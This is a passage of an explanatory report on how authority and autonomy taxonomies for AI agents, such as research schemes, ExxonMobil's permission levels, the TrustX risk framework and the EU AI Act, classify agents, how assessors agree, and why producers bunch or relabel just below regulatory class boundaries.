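# How authority taxonomies for AI agents shape what builders do and what regulators see

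## What an authority taxonomy is and why classification has consequences

An authority taxonomy sorts AI agents into classes by how much they may do, or in fact do, without a person's involvement, and attaches duties to each class. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions through tools, such as a web browser or a payment system, rather than only producing text. Companies and researchers have published several of these taxonomies. They usually range from agents that act only on a person's command to agents that a person merely watches, with stricter controls for agents that act more independently, as in the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026).

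An online shop might use an agent to handle refunds. When a customer writes that a parcel arrived broken, the agent looks up the order, decides whether the shop owes money and, if so, calls the payment tool. *Policy Overview*, a documentation page from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, gives a sample rule that lets such an agent process a refund only when the amount is below $500. A software gateway outside the agent's own code checks every request against the rules, blocks any request that no rule permits, and logs the decision.

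The refund agent's class determines how people control its payments and affects who is to blame for a wrong one. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) sets out five levels of allowed autonomy for reviews inside the oil company ExxonMobil. At the second level, the agent would only recommend a refund, and an employee would pay it. At the third, the agent would pay, but only if an employee approved the payment or the shop could undo it or limit the damage. At the fourth, managers would set the goal and limits beforehand, and nobody would approve individual refunds. A wrong refund at the second level would be an employee's decision based on bad advice, whereas Zheng and colleagues expect failures at the fourth to come more often from design errors.

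The agent with the $500 rule could belong at the third or fourth level, depending on whether a refund counts as reversible. Zheng and colleagues treat a change to a code repository as reversible and a command to a chemical plant as irreversible. A refund falls between the two because the shop can ask for its money back but may not get it, so two honest reviewers could class the agent differently.

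Outside a single company, a class can also carry legal duties. Suppose a law put agents in a light class if a clerk approves every payment, and in a heavy class otherwise. A shop with a refund agent in the light class would keep its ordinary sales records, and the clerk and manager would handle any mistaken refund themselves. If the agent were in the heavy class, the shop would have to write a risk assessment before launch, log every refund decision and report serious failures to a regulator, even though the model and most of the code could be identical.

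### Authority, autonomy and capability

An agent's capability is what it can technically do. Its authority is what it is allowed to do without a further human decision. Its autonomy is how much it actually does without human involvement.

The refund agent's capability, authority and autonomy can easily differ. If the payment tool accepts any sum, the agent is capable of refunding $5,000, but it has authority only for refunds under $500. Its autonomy depends on how closely staff check its decisions. In the first weeks, a manager may check every refund before it is paid, including the $20 ones that the rule allows, which gives the agent less autonomy than authority. A year later, the clerk who must sign off large refunds may be approving all of them unread. The agent then decides $900 refunds in practice, although it still has no authority to do so.

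The gap between capability and authority is the easier one to see. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a research agent that can write a valid broker order but isn't permitted to place one. The paper also distinguishes permissions from instructions. Telling the refund agent in its prompt to keep refunds small may influence what it proposes, but enforcing a limit requires something like the gateway. Even the gateway has a test mode that logs its decisions without blocking anything, so a shop that left it in that mode could still issue $900 refunds despite a $500 limit.

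Authority also depends on where the agent works. *ARC* (2026) argues that capability belongs to the system, whereas permission depends on both the system and its setting. A machine that may run unattended in a warehouse does not automatically have permission to do so in a care home. So inspecting an agent is not enough to determine its authority. In Zheng and colleagues' procedure, reviewers first assess what the system can do, which sets a ceiling, and then choose a permitted level at or below it after weighing risk, reversibility and accountability. For example, reviewers rated a data-engineering agent in use at the company high on capability but deliberately held it to a lower level of permission.

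Researchers agree less about autonomy. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define it as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. By this definition, a very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each step, and an agent whose only tool is a calculator can have high autonomy if it runs all day unsupervised. Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, define autonomy by how independently an agent carries out its decisions in practice. This second definition is more useful for judging a taxonomy, because human involvement in the refund agent's work changes between its first weeks and a year later, even though its design stays the same.

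Trumpler and colleagues also tested whether autonomy is linked to performance. They put agents into a simulated beer distribution game, in which firms along a supply chain order stock from one another, and compared each firm's costs with an autonomy score. The link was weak, and more autonomy helped firms far up the chain but hurt those near the customer. One simulation is limited evidence for a general claim, and cost is only a rough measure of capability, but the result counts against treating a high autonomy level as a sign of a better agent.

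Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code, and with its models through their programming interface. Experienced users more often let the agent proceed without approving each step, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, and the heaviest users let it run for more than forty minutes at a stretch. Experienced users also interrupted it more often when something looked wrong. A class that recorded only the permission setting would capture the wider authority they gave the agent but miss their more frequent interventions.

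### How classifications drop out of sight

Science and technology studies (STS) is the branch of social research that examines how people make scientific knowledge and technical systems, and how those systems shape what people do. Some STS researchers have spent years studying the mundane parts of these systems, such as forms, codes and filing schemes.

The central STS work on classification for this report is Bowker and Star's *Sorting Things Out* (1999), which studies the international coding of diseases, the sorting of tuberculosis patients, the classification of nursing work and the racial classes of apartheid South Africa. It argues that people build classifications into paper forms, software and working routines, then stop noticing them until something breaks or somebody objects. Even when unnoticed, these classifications affect who gets what. As the book puts it, "classifications and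 standards give advantage or they give suffering." In its extreme case, South Africa, more than 100,000 people formally appealed against the race that officials had assigned them, and most of them lost.

Bowker and Star argue that every category unavoidably favours some point of view and silences another. They call this an ethical choice and therefore dangerous. For them, the danger is a reason to find out who made the choice and how, rather than to classify less.

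The $500 limit is a small example. Some manager picked the number, possibly in an afternoon, and it takes up a few characters at the end of a software rule. A customer returning a $480 coat gets her money in a minute, while one returning a $520 coat waits for a clerk. After a few months this is just how refunds work, and nobody at the shop thinks of it as a decision about customers.

How far the thesis applies to AI agents is uncertain. Bowker and Star worked from case studies, which show in detail that something can happen but not how often it does. The systems they studied were also mostly old and settled. The taxonomies for AI agents are new, and people still argue about them in public, so their fading into the background is still a prediction. The parts already written into software, like the refund rule, seem most likely to fade first.

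### Classification and standard

Bowker and Star define a classification as a set of boxes into which people put things to do some work with them. An ideal classification applies consistent principles, has boxes that do not overlap, and has a box for everything. They report that no working system they examined met these conditions, and they doubt that any could.

The refund agent breaks the condition about overlap. Suppose the shop lets it pay small refunds on its own and sends large ones to a clerk. AWS recommends a similar arrangement for claims processing, with one policy that lets the agent act on routine cases and requires human sign-off on exceptions. The refund agent then belongs in one class for a $30 refund and another for a $900 refund. Under a scheme that allows only one class per agent, somebody has to choose between the two.

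A standard is a set of agreed rules for making something. It lasts, applies in more than one workplace, and often has the backing of a law or a professional body. Sorting agents into five levels is classification, while a requirement that every agent at the fourth level keep its log in a particular format would be a standard. The two overlap, since any standard at least divides what complies from what does not, and a classification can itself become a standard. ExxonMobil's levels are a local scheme, so the company can redraw them when it likes. If regulators, insurers and customers all adopted them, redrawing one boundary would mean changing contracts, software and perhaps statutes. Bowker and Star stress that standards are expensive to change and that the best one does not reliably win, since an early lead or good marketing may be enough. A hastily drawn boundary can therefore stay in force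 long after the reasons for it have gone.

### Gaming, leftovers and uncounted work

Studies of classification describe many side effects, three of which bear most directly on what builders do with an authority taxonomy and what regulators can learn from one.

Boundary gaming means changing a product, its description or its measurement mainly to qualify for a class with lighter requirements. For example, an air traveller whose suitcase is a kilogram over the limit might take out her boots to wear and move other items into her coat pockets. She avoids the surcharge, but the aircraft still carries the same weight.

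A residual category holds whatever fits nowhere else, under a label such as "other" or "minimal risk". Bowker and Star counted seven such folders on one of their own computers, including "misc.", "misc. correspondence" and "fun". These folders are convenient for the person filing, but other people can learn from the labels only that the contents didn't fit elsewhere.

Invisible work is labour that a system depends on but that its categories do not record. For example, a hospital bill may list the room but not the nursing. Bowker and Star quote a nurse who said, "We were just thrown in with the cost of the room." An administrator who knew the hospital only through its bills could not have known that the nursing took place.

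None of these examples involves AI. Applying them to agents is an argument by analogy until someone observes the same effect among agents, and the analogy holds only if someone affected by a classification can react to it.

### Why a builder can react and a microbe cannot

Nineteenth-century quarantine rules show the difference between classifying people and classifying microbes. Bowker and Star recount that ships that had called at ports on the route back from Mecca received a clean bill of health only after waiting long enough for any infection on board to show itself. Waiting cost money, and a black market in clean bills soon appeared. A false bill had no effect on the microbes, but the people who bought one knew what the label meant and what it cost them.

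In *The Social Construction of What*, the philosopher Ian Hacking (1999) draws a general distinction between interactive and indifferent classifications. An interactive classification can change the people it covers, because they or those around them know of it and institutions act on it. Things covered by an indifferent classification, such as quarks, do not respond to it in this way. Interactive classifications produce what Hacking named the looping effect, which *Capricious Kinds* (Laimann, 2020) breaks into two phases. People first change in response to a classification, and experts then revise it when it no longer fits.

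People can respond to a classification without hearing its label. Hacking's example is hyperactive children. Schools once put them in bare classrooms with curtained windows and a teacher in a plain black dress, so the classification affected them through the classroom.

The anthropologist Mary Douglas objected to Hacking that microbes are in a loop too, because they evolve resistance to the drugs people use against them. Hacking agreed that microbes adapt but denied that they do so because they are aware of what people are doing. He made the same point about animals. Whether the law counts a Shetland pony as a horse may matter a good deal to the pony, "but not because the ponies know the law."

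An AI agent is roughly like the pony in that it doesn't respond to how it is classified, but its builder can. The builder can read the class definitions before writing any code, estimate the cost of falling into a stricter class, and then lower a spending limit, add an approval step or reword the product description to avoid it. A language model can also read a taxonomy, but the argument about builders doesn't depend on whether that would change its behaviour. If enough builders react, the class no longer contains the agents it was written for, and the regulator has to revise it.

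This stretches Hacking's idea. He was writing about people whose sense of themselves changes with the label, whereas a builder owns the thing classified and responds to cost. In *Kinds of People*, Hacking (2006) rejected his earlier notion that interactive kinds form a distinct class, and described looping as interaction among a classification, the people classified, institutions, experts and the knowledge they produce. This later version suits AI agents better because it emphasizes whether somebody knows the scheme and whether an institution attaches consequences to it. If a taxonomy imposes no duties, a builder has little reason to react to it.

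Douglas's objection still has some force here. Even if no builder ever planned around a class, shops would buy fewer heavy-class agents if those agents cost more to document and insure, and the market would fill with light-class ones. A regulator who counted the agents in each class could not tell from the count alone whether anyone had intended this.

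## The schemes used to classify AI agents, and who assigns the class

The number of agents in each class depends on which scheme is used and who assigns the classes. Researchers, companies and legislators have produced several schemes that cover AI agents. Four of the schemes below have five levels each, which makes them look more alike than they are. An agent may be at level three in one scheme because it often consults its user, and at level three in another because an oil company decided that it could undo the agent's mistakes.

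The designers of these schemes don't share a definition of an agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no standard definition in research or industry. OpenAI describes agents as systems that accomplish tasks independently on a user's behalf, whereas Anthropic reserves the word for systems in which a language model directs its own steps and use of tools. A fixed program that calls a language model at two set points could meet OpenAI's definition but would not meet Anthropic's.

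### Sorting by the human's role

Feng and colleagues sort agents into five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They illustrate every level with the same model, tools and request, which is for help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy. At the first level, the user runs the research, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report on request. At the second, the user and agent divide the work, and the user can edit the agent's drafts or take over a task. At the third, the agent plans and carries out the work but asks which literature to pursue, and the user can comment but not take over. At the fourth, the agent stops only when it needs something like a password or approval for a consequential step. At the fifth, the agent delivers a finished report, and the user can only read the activity log or shut the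 agent down.

An agent's level can't be determined from its model and tools, since these stay the same throughout. Feng and colleagues propose that a third party, such as a government institute, a non-profit or a company, issue an autonomy certificate that states the highest level at which an agent may operate with given tools in a given setting. The developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an argument, with evidence, that the agent will behave at the claimed level and no higher. The certifier would run private tests, then issue the certificate or ask for a revised agent or argument. A developer who later gave the agent a new tool would have to renew the certificate.

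To find an agent's level, a tester first runs it on a set of tasks without help. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as a fifth-level agent. If not, the tester repeats the tasks with a user who may approve or reject steps, then with one who also gives advice, and so on until the agent reaches that rate. The level therefore depends on the rate chosen: a refund agent that correctly settles 92 of 100 test complaints by itself is at the fifth level if the required rate is 90 percent, but not if it is 95. Feng and colleagues wanted to keep the level separate from capability, but the test links the two because a better model needs less help. They present the procedure as a sketch and report no results from it.

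Feng and colleagues hope that certificates would also improve AI companies' own safety rules. Anthropic and Google DeepMind, among others, use an agent's ability to complete certain tasks by itself as a risk threshold. Suppose a company tests whether agents can earn money on their own, and a fifth-level agent succeeds while a fourth-level agent fails. A pass-or-fail result would make the fourth-level agent look safer, but the two pose similar risks if the fourth-level agent would have succeeded after one click of approval from its user.

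*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (Soder, Smakman and colleagues, 2025) also focuses on the user's control, but uses it to work out who should be liable when an agent causes harm. It draws on British law on self-driving cars, which makes the company behind the driving system, not the person in the driver's seat, answerable for how the car drives while it is driving itself. The paper applies this principle to five levels of agent autonomy, with more of the liability moving to developers as users have less influence over when and how an agent acts.

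In the paper's executive summary, responsibility starts to pass to developers at level three, but in the main text, users remain in charge through level three and liability moves away from them at level four. If a level-three agent pays the wrong person, its owner would share the loss under the first account and bear most of it under the second.

Soder and colleagues expect courts and insurers to use the levels. A court would usually classify an agent after something had gone wrong, using logs and witnesses, whereas a certifier has to predict what the agent will do. Soder and colleagues also warn against applying their principle mechanically, since people who bear no liability for a highly autonomous agent may deploy it carelessly. They had little evidence that the British rules work even for cars, because self-driving cars were not yet on British roads when they wrote.

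### Sorting by permission

Zheng and colleagues designed a scheme for ExxonMobil that records how much independence the company will allow an AI agent. Their nicknames for the five levels describe the human's part: hands on, instructions on, eyes on, mind on and mind off. Reviewers use the company's existing risk questionnaires to judge whether the risk at a proposed level is acceptable, and choose a lower level if it is not. If the risk is too high even at the first level, where a person controls everything, the team has to redesign the application. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay within the first three levels.

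One of their two examples is an assistant for oil-field engineers, who have to review about 20,000 field reports a year. The assistant can query databases, read engineering drawings and calculate equipment sizes. Reviewers judged it capable of carrying out tasks under supervision (level three) but permit it only to advise (level two). Nobody can check its conclusions against an independent record, and a company cannot easily retrieve a wrongly sized part from a well.

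The other example, the data-engineering agent, runs at level three because staff can verify and reverse what it does. Zheng and colleagues consider level two equally workable and would let a company move between the two as its confidence grows. The level therefore depends on how much an organisation is ready to delegate as well as on facts about the software, so two companies could correctly assign identical agents to different levels.

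Both systems contain several smaller agents under a supervisor. Zheng and colleagues rate the capability of the combined system, because a group can do more than its members can alone. In the data-engineering system, each smaller agent reaches capability level three, but together they find, diagnose and repair a fault, so the combined system reaches level four.

*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) classifies a single task and action within a particular clinical workflow, rather than a whole agent. Its levels are A0 for supplying information only, A1 for advice, A2 for actions that a human confirms, A3 for delegated action within bounds, and A4 for management that adapts as it goes. The most important boundaries are those between A1 and A2 and between A2 and A3. At A2, the system starts to prepare orders that a computer could execute, and a person must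 give explicit, informed approval in each case before an order is released. At A3, that case-by-case approval is no longer required.

A hospital assistant could therefore be at A1 when it suggests a drug and at A2 when it drafts the prescription for a doctor to release. The same approach would put the shop's refund agent at A3 when it pays a $30 refund by itself and at A2 when a clerk must approve a $900 refund. The drawback is that an agent with ten tasks needs at least ten classes, and a regulator who asks how many autonomous agents a hospital runs will not get a single number.

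### Scoring several properties

Other designers doubt that one scale can describe an agent. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) grade an agent's degree of automation, the complexity of the goals it can handle, and its generality, which ranges from specialising in one task to working across fields. For example, a chess program that plays thousands of games without supervision is highly automated but not general. They consider goal complexity critical for governance because, together with generality, it determines how much valuable work an agent can do and where it might replace human labour.

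A profile of this kind describes an agent well but does not specify which duties apply. TrustX Agent Risk Classification (ARC) also assigns a single risk tier (low, medium or high) and an autonomy level. According to the Responsible AI Institute's *Why Is Agent Risk Classification So Important?*, assessors look at twelve dimensions in four groups: how independently the agent decides, what it can act on, how far people can control or reverse what it does, and what sensitive data it can reach. Their report gives the reasons for the tier and lists the controls that follow from it.

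Any scheme of this type needs a rule for combining the answers, and the rule can matter more than the answers. Suppose a refund agent scores badly on reversibility but well on the other eleven dimensions. The agent is high-risk if one bad score is enough for the top tier, but probably low-risk if assessors average the scores.

The institute wants organisations to classify an agent before deployment and again whenever its powers change, because small changes add up. Staff may drop a confirmation step, connect another data source and raise a limit, each for a good reason, until the company is running a powerful agent under the rules it wrote for a limited pilot. This seems plausible, but the institute is promoting its own product and gives no figures on how often it happens.

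### The EU AI Act

The schemes above are proposals, products or internal procedures. The European Union's AI Act is the main legally binding scheme that applies to agents, but it has no class for them. It applies because its definition of an AI system covers machine-based systems "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", which includes both refund agents and spam filters.

The Act has four risk levels. It prohibits a short list of practices, such as social scoring. Companies may sell high-risk systems, the next level down, only if they meet strict requirements. Systems such as chatbots and generators of synthetic images are subject to transparency duties, so that people know they are dealing with AI. Everything else is low or minimal risk and has almost no duties attached. The levels can overlap, since a high-risk system that talks to people is also subject to transparency duties.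 Separate rules apply to general-purpose models, the large language models on which most agents run.

A system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of a product, for which other EU law already requires an outside assessment, as with some machinery. Or its use may be listed in Annex III, which covers sensitive areas such as education, employment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems.

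Moving up to the high-risk class is expensive. The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* cites a 2021 estimate, from research for the European Commission, the EU's executive, that a firm with 50 employees would spend €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year on compliance for one product. The institute stresses that such estimates are uncertain. Even at half that cost, a small firm would care a great deal whether its product was classed as high risk.

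Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, meaning the use the provider describes in its instructions, technical documents and advertising. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the Commission will treat a system as high-risk if the provider presents it as suitable for all kinds of work and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Ruling out those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the examples or sales material promote them. This matters for agents because companies often sell them as general helpers. Software sold as an agent for handling refunds may stay out of the high-risk class, but could fall into it if the provider used the slogan "does any office job" instead.

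Human approval does not lower the class. The Irish law firm Arthur Cox explains in its commentary on the draft that the law requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so a provider cannot cite that oversight to avoid the category. The firm adds that the Commission wants complex and agentic systems assessed as a whole, much as Zheng and colleagues assess capability.

The provider makes the assessment, which the Commission calls a self-assessment, and market surveillance authorities supervise it. A customer that buys an agent outside the high-risk class and uses it for a high-risk task takes on the provider's duties. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission planned to adopt a final version of the guidelines by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy, a compliance-software vendor.

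The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 but applies in stages. Its prohibitions have applied since February 2025. The transparency duties followed on 2 August 2026, according to Piñeiro's *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores* (2026). A 2026 amendment, the AI Omnibus, postponed the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products and their safety components. The Act will not take full effect until August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date.

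No provider of an agent has yet had to meet the high-risk duties, so nobody has observed how providers classify agents when those duties are at stake. The evidence so far comes from practice exercises.

### One refund agent under four schemes

Take the shop's refund agent again, with a clerk approving anything of $500 or more.

In Feng and colleagues' scheme, the clerk is an approver, so the agent is at the fourth level. But they define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which here is the customer. She cannot approve a payment or steer the agent, so she is closest to an observer, and that puts the agent at the fifth level. Zheng and colleagues' scheme leaves the agent at the third or fourth level, because a refund is only partly reversible.

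The Responsible AI Institute considers an assistant that carries out transactions, reaches several internal systems and works without human review "not a low-risk system", regardless of how it is marketed. The refund agent does all of this for small refunds, so it belongs in the medium or high tier. The AI Act, however, does not list refunds for broken parcels as a sensitive use. The agent has transparency duties under the Act because it talks to customers, but few other duties.

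Two changes show why the answers differ. If the clerk approves every refund, however small, the agent clearly fits the third level of the ExxonMobil scheme and its ARC tier may fall, but its class under the AI Act stays the same. If the agent also ranks job applicants, with a manager approving each shortlist, it becomes high-risk under the Act unless the exemption applies, because employment is on the Act's list. Its level under Feng and colleagues' scheme need not change, because a person still approves the important steps.

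The AI Act classifies agents mostly by what they are for, and the other three schemes classify them mostly by who controls them. A regulator who knew how many high-risk agents were on the European market would therefore not know how many of them acted alone, and even a long list of fully autonomous agents might include none that the Act counts as high-risk.

| Scheme | Unit classified | Criterion | Who assigns the class | Consequence |
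|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | An agent with given tools in a given setting | The user's role | A third party, on the developer's evidence | A certificate that caps the agent's autonomy |
| Soder and colleagues | An agent | The user's control, the agent's scope and its access to tools | Mainly courts and insurers | A division of liability between user and developer |
| Zheng and colleagues | A whole application in its setting | The independence the company will allow | Company reviewers | Permission to deploy at that level |
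| Liu and Liu | One task and action in a clinical workflow | Who authorises execution, and whether case by case | — | Recorded permissions and a safety case |
| ARC, from the Responsible AI Institute | An agentic system | Twelve dimensions of risk | The organisation that deploys it | A risk tier with matching controls |
| EU AI Act | An AI system with its intended purpose | The risk of the use | The provider, under supervision | Legal duties or a ban |

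### When providers classify themselves

Under the AI Act, the company that picks the class must also meet the requirements that come with it. ExxonMobil's reviewers work for the same firm as the developers but do not have to build the extra controls themselves. An outside certifier has less at stake, although one that depends on developers' fees would have an interest in keeping them happy. Even a provider that wants to follow the rules may find them hard to apply.

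Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, turned the EU AI Act's rules into an online questionnaire, which 78 employees of one large industrial company used. Eleven of them were observed as they each classified a system from their own job. They had trouble with the definition of an AI system and with the term "safety component", which other EU laws define differently. Several answered the question about prohibited practices by imagining how someone might misuse the system instead of considering its intended use, which often led them to the wrong class. In a follow-up survey, only half felt confident about using the questionnaire without help.

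The other 67 used a revised version on their own. Of these, 21 reported difficulties with particular questions, and nine of those 21 named the question of whether other EU product law required an outside assessment. To answer it, an engineer has to know the scope and procedures of up to 20 other laws. The observed participants also struggled more when a system had many functions or undecided features. Agents often fit that description, so they may be harder to classify than ordinary software, but Schnitzer and colleagues did not compare the two.

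In a larger exercise, appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023), a single team classified 106 examples of AI in companies under the law. appliedAI is a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in business. The team took the examples from a public library, and they covered ten functions such as purchasing, marketing and human resources. For each example, the team asked whether it was an AI system, whether the law covered it, whether the law prohibited it and, if not, whether it was high-risk.

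The team found one system that might be prohibited, 19 that were high-risk and 44 that were low-risk. It could not conclusively classify the other 42, nearly 40 percent, so the high-risk share could be anywhere from 18 to 58 percent. The uncertainty varied widely by business function. Nine of the ten systems in human resources were clearly high-risk, and 13 of the 14 in marketing and sales were clearly low-risk, but in accounting and finance seven out of ten were unclear.

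Some of the trouble came from the wording of the law. The team could not tell whether a system that used cameras to look for damage on passing trains was a safety component, because the cameras were not part of any train but a missed crack could still cause an accident. They were also unsure whether software that suggests routes to a truck driver "allocates tasks", which would bring it under the rules on employment. The team thought this might depend on whether the driver would get into trouble for ignoring a suggestion. An assessor could not find that out by studying the software, because it depends on how the employer treats its drivers.

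The 40 percent figure has several limitations. The team published it in March 2023, more than a year before the final law, and worked from three drafts by the Commission, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states. As the appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database* notes, the team did not consider the exemption in Article 6(3). Some descriptions were too short to classify with confidence, and more detail would have reduced the number of unclear cases. appliedAI also argued that unclear rules slow investment, so it had a reason to look for them. It reported that European officials would have put most of the unclear cases in the lower class. The examples were ordinary business AI, and the study did not examine agents as a group.

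A later study by the appliedAI Institute for Europe classified 628 German start-ups under the final Act, combining a language model's classifications with human review. It could not conclusively classify 69 of them, or 11 percent. This does not show that the law became clearer, because the later study used a different method and gave each start-up the class of its riskiest product. Classification again failed because information was missing or because the class depended on how a customer would use the product.

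### Measuring whether assessors agree

A case is unclear when an assessor admits to being unsure, but two assessors can also disagree when both are sure. The 2023 study raised this question with the European institutions ("Do different people agree with each other?") but did not test whether assessors agree.

The obvious measure is raw agreement, the share of cases that two assessors put in the same class. It can mislead when one class is much more common than the other. Two people who call nearly every agent low-risk will agree most of the time even if neither has looked at the agents. In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction, now known as Cohen's kappa:

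κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance if each assessor assigned labels at random but used each label as often as before. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance.

Suppose two assessors each rate the same 100 agents high or low. Each rates 30 of them high, and they agree on 80. By chance, both would rate 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 percent of the agents high and 0.7 × 0.7 = 49 percent low, so pₑ is 0.58. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52, roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The assessors agree on 20 high agents and 60 low ones, and each rates ten agents high that the other rates low. If one assessor rates an agent high, there is therefore a one-in-three chance that the other rates it low.

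Two assessors can agree on 80 percent of agents without agreeing that any agent is high-risk. If each rates ten of 100 agents high and they agree on 80, both rated all 80 of those low, and kappa is about −0.11.

Kappa does not show which way the disagreements run, which matters for self-classification. If a regulator calls 40 of the 100 agents high and the providers call only 20 high, all among those 40, the two sides again agree on 80 agents. Kappa is about 0.55, slightly higher than in the first example, but all 20 disagreements now favour the providers. Anyone who publishes a kappa for a scheme with self-classification should also publish the full table of both sides' answers.

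Anyone measuring agreement on a five-level scheme must also decide whether larger disagreements should count more. Plain kappa treats a dispute between levels three and four the same as one between levels one and five, while weighted kappa counts the larger gap more heavily. Two assessors who rely on the same misleading product description may agree perfectly on the wrong level, and neither version of kappa would detect the mistake.

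For AI agents, these calculations still lack data. Zheng and colleagues want criteria clear enough for different reviewers to reach the same conclusion, but they leave it to future work to measure how much reviewers' judgments vary. Liu and Liu say that independent researchers must still evaluate agreement on their clinical levels. Soder and colleagues call measuring autonomy levels an open research problem, and neither they nor Feng and colleagues publish an agreement figure. The Responsible AI Institute recommends a "defensible, repeatable assessment", but its account of ARC gives no figure showing that two assessors would reach the same result.

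## Why producers cluster just below a class boundary

A builder may design an agent to fall just short of the class with heavier requirements, and two assessors who agree completely about the agent can still miss this. Economists use the term "bunching" for an excess of cases on the favourable side of a boundary. They have measured it in several industries, and a short calculation shows why producers who want to limit costs would do it even if none of them meant to cheat.

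### A model with one boundary

Suppose a scheme gives every agent a score for its authority. Raising the refund agent's spending limit would raise its score. Each producer has a preferred score, a₀, at which its product would earn the most if there were no rules. Choosing some other score, a, costs the producer money:

loss = (k/2)(a₀ − a)²

The loss grows faster when k is larger. Because the change is squared, the loss is very small at first and climbs steeply as the change grows. A shop would hardly notice if its agent's refund limit fell from $500 to $480, but if it fell to $50, clerks would be handling most refunds again.

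If the agent's score is at or above the boundary, a*, the producer must also pay a fixed cost, C, for duties such as risk assessment and record-keeping. C does not depend on how far the score is above the boundary. A boundary where the cost jumps like this is called a notch.

A producer who prefers a score below a* simply builds the agent it wants. One who prefers a higher score has two sensible options. It can build its preferred agent and pay C, or it can drop to just below a* and lose about (k/2)(a₀ − a*)². Stopping somewhere in between makes no sense, since the producer would have a worse product and still pay C. It therefore drops if

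(k/2)(a₀ − a*)² < C, or equivalently a₀ − a* < √(2C/k)

In a hypothetical example, k/2 is €10,000, the cost of the duties (C) is €90,000 and the boundary is at 10. The square root of 90,000/10,000 is 3, so every producer who prefers a score between 10 and 13 moves below 10. A producer who prefers 11 gives up €10,000 to save €90,000, and one who prefers 12 gives up €40,000. At 13 the two options cost the same, and above 13 paying for the duties is cheaper.

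Suppose producers' preferred scores are spread evenly from 0 to 20, with 100 producers for each point. Without the rule, 1,000 agents would score 10 or more, but the rule reduces that to 700. The other 300 score just below 10, leaving none between 10 and 13. Real data would be messier, because some producers don't know the rule and others can't hit a score exactly.

Making the duties cheaper reduces the range of producers who move, but less than proportionally. To halve that range from 3 points to 1.5, the regulator would have to cut C to a quarter of its current value, or €22,500. Even a duty costing €100 would lead every producer within a tenth of a point above the boundary to move below it.

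A gradual duty has a much weaker effect. If its cost rose by €10,000 for each point above 10, the duty would still cost €90,000 for an agent with a score of 19, but most producers above the boundary would lower their scores by only half a point. Only the 50 who prefer scores between 10 and 10.5 would end up at 10.

### Changing the label instead of the agent

The model so far assumes that a producer can lower an agent's score only by making the agent do less. Often it can instead change how the agent is described or measured, without changing the agent itself. Relabelling has its own costs, such as lawyers' fees and the risk of a penalty. These probably rise with the gap between the true score and the reported one, since it is harder to pass off a 15 as a 9 than to pass off an 11 as a 9.

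Suppose that relabelling costs €20,000 for each point above the boundary. The producer then picks the cheapest of three options:

| Preferred score | Reduce real authority | Relabel | Meet the duties | Cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | €10,000 | €20,000 | €90,000 | Reduce |
| 12.5 | €62,500 | €50,000 | €90,000 | Relabel |
| 14 | €160,000 | €80,000 | €90,000 | Relabel |
| 15 | €250,000 | €100,000 | €90,000 | Meet the duties |

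Producers who prefer scores from 10 to 12 reduce their agents' authority, those from 12 to 14.5 relabel their agents, and those above 14.5 take on the duties. With 100 producers per point, 450 agents now cluster just below the boundary, but only 200 of them do less than they would without the rule. Without the option to relabel, the 100 producers between 12 and 13 would also have reduced their agents' authority.

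If relabelling cost €40,000 no matter how far a producer was above the boundary of 12, every producer above it would relabel. The heavy class would be empty, even though hundreds of agents would still be doing the things the regulator meant it to cover.

The model shows that bunching is a normal response to a notch, but not how much to expect. Nobody has yet measured bunching among AI agents, so the evidence comes from other fields.

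### Hospitals and the better-paid diagnosis

Medicare, the American public insurance programme mainly for older people, has paid hospitals by class since 1983. Each stay belongs to a diagnosis-related group, based on the main diagnosis and any complications, and each group has its own price. The hospital supplies the diagnosis codes, so to a large extent it classifies its own patients. Hospitals benefit from placing patients above a boundary, because Medicare pays more for sicker patients. Moving patients into better-paid groups is called upcoding.

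A 1988 reform caused large price changes for 43 percent of Medicare admissions. *How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?* (Dafny 2005) used the reform to test whether hospitals would change their care or their coding. It found little evidence that hospitals admitted more patients with the diagnoses that now paid better, or treated those patients more intensively. Hospitals, especially for-profit ones, mainly moved patients into the codes with the largest price increases, which in the model's terms means that relabelling cost less than changing the product.

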